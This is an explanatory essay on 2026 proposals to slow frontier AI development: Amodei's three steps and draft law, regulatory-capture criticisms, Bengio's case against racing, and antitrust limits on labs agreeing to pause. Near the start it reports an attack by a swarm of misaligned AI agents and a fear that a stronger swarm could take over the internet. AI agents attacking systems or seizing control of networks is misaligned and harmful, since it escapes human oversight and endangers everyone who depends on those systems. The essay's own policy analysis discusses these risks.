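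On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons to slow down. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

1. Each lab gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have.
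2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government support.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did, and has since begun working with such evaluators. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk responded favourably to the essay. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Hassabis also backed it.

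In November Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs, and would let the government block risky training. It would also limit how fast AI can improve itself, perhaps by making a lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one. He still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

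David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company is shaping the rules to suit itself. Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* criticised Amodei's earlier proposals on similar grounds in 2025. Karpf, who favours regulation, also objects that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower one, and does not think the industry should set its own pace.

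The charge fits some of the proposals better than others. Large companies can afford audits more easily than small ones, so audit requirements could keep new competitors out. But a speed limit on the strongest models would restrict whoever is ahead and give followers time to catch up, so a leading company would have little reason to want one if it cared only about its lead. A more practical weakness is that a chief executive can call for a law and continue at full speed until Congress passes one.

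Rules for American labs might also just help foreign rivals instead of domestic ones, especially as American companies are already adopting Chinese models. However, *America First*, an online essay, suggests that slower progress in the United States would probably slow open models elsewhere too, though it presents this as speculation.

In his appeal to lab staff, Bengio rejected the argument from competition because he thinks no lab is ready to build such AI safely. He also pointed out that Altman and Amodei gave the UN Security Council speeches much like his own, yet their companies have kept racing. If no lab is ready, it matters much less which one builds it first. Suppose a careful lab had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless one 12%. If the careful lab won, the risk would be two percentage points lower, but the race might use up the years in which researchers could have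 reduced both figures much further. The argument for staying in the race therefore depends on one lab being much safer than its rivals, and the summer's incidents at both OpenAI and Anthropic make that harder to believe.

### Whether labs may agree to slow down

In June the Anthropic Institute, part of the company, wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. An agreement to do this might be illegal, as Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids competitors from conspiring to restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some kinds, including agreements to limit output, without considering any justification. A joint promise to stop developing and releasing models looks a lot like an agreement to limit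 output.

Even a court that agreed to weigh the benefits might not accept safety as one of them. A society of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected that argument. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient when the risk is catastrophic and falls on people who never dealt with the companies. But a lab's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation and triple damages.

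The legal risk depends on how the labs arrange a pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a lab stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, and the other labs then pause similar models. A formal contract between the labs would be the riskiest. Separate contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend, though one lab's failed test would still hold back another's products. The commitments and penalties that would make a pause work are also the evidence a prosecutor would need to prove an agreement.

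Congress could remove most of the antitrust risk by requiring labs to stop when a model crosses a defined threshold, because labs that stop to comply with a law are not conspiring. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could also explain in new guidelines how they would treat cooperation on safety. The two agencies have opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors, and several submissions ask them to protect safety work.

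A lab that decides on its own to pause under public pressure runs little antitrust risk, because it has made no agreement with its competitors. Campaigners can therefore ask every lab at once for the same pause, which the labs could not arrange among themselves without antitrust risk.
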